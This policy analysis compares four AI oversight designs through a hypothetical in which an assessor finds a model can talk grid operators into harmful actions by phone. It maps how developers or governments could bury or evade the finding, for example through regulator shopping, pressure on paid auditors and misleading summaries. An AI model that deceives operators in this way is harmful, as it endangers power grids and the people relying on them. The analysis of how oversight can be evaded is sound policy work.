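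Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would learn of the finding if the assessor was working for its testing program. The bill contains no safety standard to change. The energy secretary couldn't refuse the release but could ask for more information, and the developer couldn't deploy the model until it had provided that information. This might delay the release by days or weeks, but the bill would give the secretary no way to stop it after that. The developer would mainly need to persuade the secretary not to request more information.

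Anthropic's plan would require the assessor to examine the developer's models and make its own assessment of the four risks. The assessor could publish its concerns if it left out confidential information, but the only review it must publish is of the developer's latest risk report, which could be almost six months old, so the public might hear nothing before the release. The agency could act without changing any rule if it counted the phone calls as a cyberattack, one of the four listed risks. Otherwise, a new rule or law would have to add a fifth risk, which would probably take months.

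The agency might block the release within days if it could issue orders directly. If it had to sue, a ruling could take weeks, unless the law allowed a temporary ban. Anthropic's wording also refers to the risk of models "as deployed", so it is unclear whether the agency could use this ground before release.

The limits on the agency's discretion could also let the developer block action. If the agency can't act on its own view of the risk, it needs the assessor or the developer to call the risk significant. The developer could persuade the assessor, which needs the developer's money, to write "moderate" instead. Accusing the assessor of financial dependence would be risky for the developer, because the agency could then stop the release on the ground that the assessor wasn't disinterested.

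If private auditors worked under an oversight board, the assessor could report the phone calls even though the standard omits them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen an inquiry, and to use criteria from experts when existing rules don't cover a new risk. The full report would go to the developer's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The developer could correct factual errors and take any remaining dispute to arbitration. The oversight board could revise its auditing standards with a government's approval, which would probably take several months.

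None of this would delay the release, so the developer wouldn't have to influence anyone to release the model on time. It could publish a summary that left out the phone calls, although the auditor could refuse to attest that the summary was fair. To get a favorable audit as well, the developer would have to win over the auditor, which would risk losing its accreditation if the board later inspected the work. The developer could also discredit the audit by pointing out that its own payments make up a third of the auditor's income, far above the usual 10% or 15%.

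A private regulator in a regulatory market could change the requirement fastest, because it writes its own methods. It could add a test of phone deception that afternoon if the government had set a broad outcome, such as no significant increase in the risk of large blackouts. If the government had asked only for protection against computer intrusions, the government would have to change the outcome first, which might take months. A regulator whose license let it forbid deployment could stop the release the same day.

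The developer could respond by threatening to switch to a competing regulator, taking a third of the current regulator's income with it. The government could forbid companies to switch during a dispute, but the regulator would still fear losing the client next year. The terms of the license would also determine whether the government heard about the finding. The developer would need to influence only its current regulator, or find another that had never thought to test phone calls.

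An industry body could be just as dependent on the developer. Under Hassabis's plan, for example, three developers might each provide a third of the budget. During the voluntary stage, the developer could withdraw the model from review and release it on schedule. Quarterly updates would be too slow for this case, since the next one would be six or seven weeks away on average.

Thomas's levy on computing power would remove most of the developer's financial leverage. The organization's board could learn of the finding from its own staff or directly from the developer's safety officer. The staff could order extra tests, which might take days or weeks. But a developer that contested the finding could go through settlement talks, a formal hearing, the board, the supervisor and finally a federal court. Thomas doesn't specify whether the model would stay off the market during this process, and the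 model would already have passed every test in the current rules.

A new rule would need approval from both the board and the supervisor. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. On a board like that, a united industry could stop the rule with a tie if one public governor joined it. But the developer might not get its rivals' support, since they would gain from the delay. With allies in government, the developer would probably find the supervisor easier to influence than the board, and the supervisor could reject the rule alone.

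### If the government wants the finding buried

Suppose senior officials need the model for a military program and want everyone to keep quiet. A second body helps only if it can raise an effective alarm by itself, as in the earlier example of a firm bribing two overseers.

A single agency does badly here because the president can dismiss its head. Testing under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would be classified, so the public might never learn of the phone calls, although Congress would receive yearly updates that drew on the test results. Under Anthropic's plan, a developer could quickly challenge an agency that goes too far, but nobody could challenge one that ignores a danger. The plan does leave the evaluator free to publish, and it would let states keep their own powers unless Congress passes a strong federal law.

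The government could press the auditors' oversight board by threatening to reject its standards. Members appointed by other governments might resist the pressure, since their own power grids could be vulnerable. But the board would first have to know about the finding. Brundage and colleagues specify that an oversight body receives unredacted reports at AAL-3, a level of auditing that isn't feasible yet. At lower levels, the board might see the evidence only if it happened to inspect that audit.

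A private regulator with licenses in several countries would be harder to silence. The US government could threaten its American license, but a European government could make disclosure of such findings a condition of the license it grants. The regulator would still be tempted to obey whichever government controlled its most valuable market.

Thomas designed his board partly for this situation. The president couldn't fire the governors, so they could keep investigating after an agency head would have lost the job. But the supervisor would approve the organization's budget, could veto new governors and could refuse to approve a test of phone deception. It would have to give reasons that a court could review, but that review would take much longer than two weeks. In the meantime, the governors could warn the public only if the law let them publish what they knew.

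### If the assessor is wrong

Suppose the developer is right about the simulation. Real control rooms make operators call back on a known number before acting on such a request, but the assessor never gave its operators that rule. When someone repeats the experiment with the rule in place, the operators refuse all 30 calls.

The second experiment refutes the original result but doesn't prove that the model is safe. If the model succeeded in one call out of ten, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing no successes in 30 calls, and an attacker could make thousands of calls. Anyone judging the dispute would therefore have to decide both who was right and how much evidence is enough.

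An agency that had blocked the release might be reluctant to admit its mistake, much as the FAA was slow to ground a plane it had certified. Anthropic's plan would help, because a temporary ban could lapse unless a court upheld it. The judge would still need an expert who didn't work for the agency or the developer.

Under the auditors' board, the lack of power that made a correct finding ineffective also makes a false one fairly harmless. The developer could show the auditor the error in the draft report and still release the model on time. But a false finding could frighten away customers if it became public.

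In a regulatory market, a developer with a bad regulator could move to a better one, which is an advantage of competition. But a developer that wanted to escape a correct finding would also switch, and would also say its regulator was bad. The government would have to examine the experiment itself to tell the two cases apart.

An industry body would have experts who could spot the missing rule quickly, and extra tests might settle the matter before the planned release. The other developers would have less reason to hurry. Thomas sees an advantage in members wanting their rivals scrutinized, because this encourages enforcement. But some of the governors hearing an appeal would come from companies that profit from a competitor's delay.

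A tester not paid by the developer could repeat the 30 calls with a realistic procedure in a few days, which would resolve much of the dispute. Brundage and colleagues suggest repeat audits as a way to inspect auditors, and Thomas would allow extra tests of a borderline model. But none of the four designs guarantees an independent repeat before the release date.

### The weakest point in each design

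| Design | Weakest point | How the developer could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Single public agency | An agency head whom the president can dismiss may choose not to act | Ask its allies to make sure the agency ignores the finding |
| Private auditors under an oversight board | Nobody in the system can stop a release | Release the model on schedule and dispute the audit afterward |
| Regulatory markets | Developers choose their regulator, and the government can't tell from results which regulators prevent rare disasters | Threaten to leave, or move to a regulator that doesn't test for phone deception |
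| Industry body modeled on FINRA | A new test needs approval from both the board and the supervisor, and the model has already passed the old ones | Persuade either of them to delay the new test until after the release |
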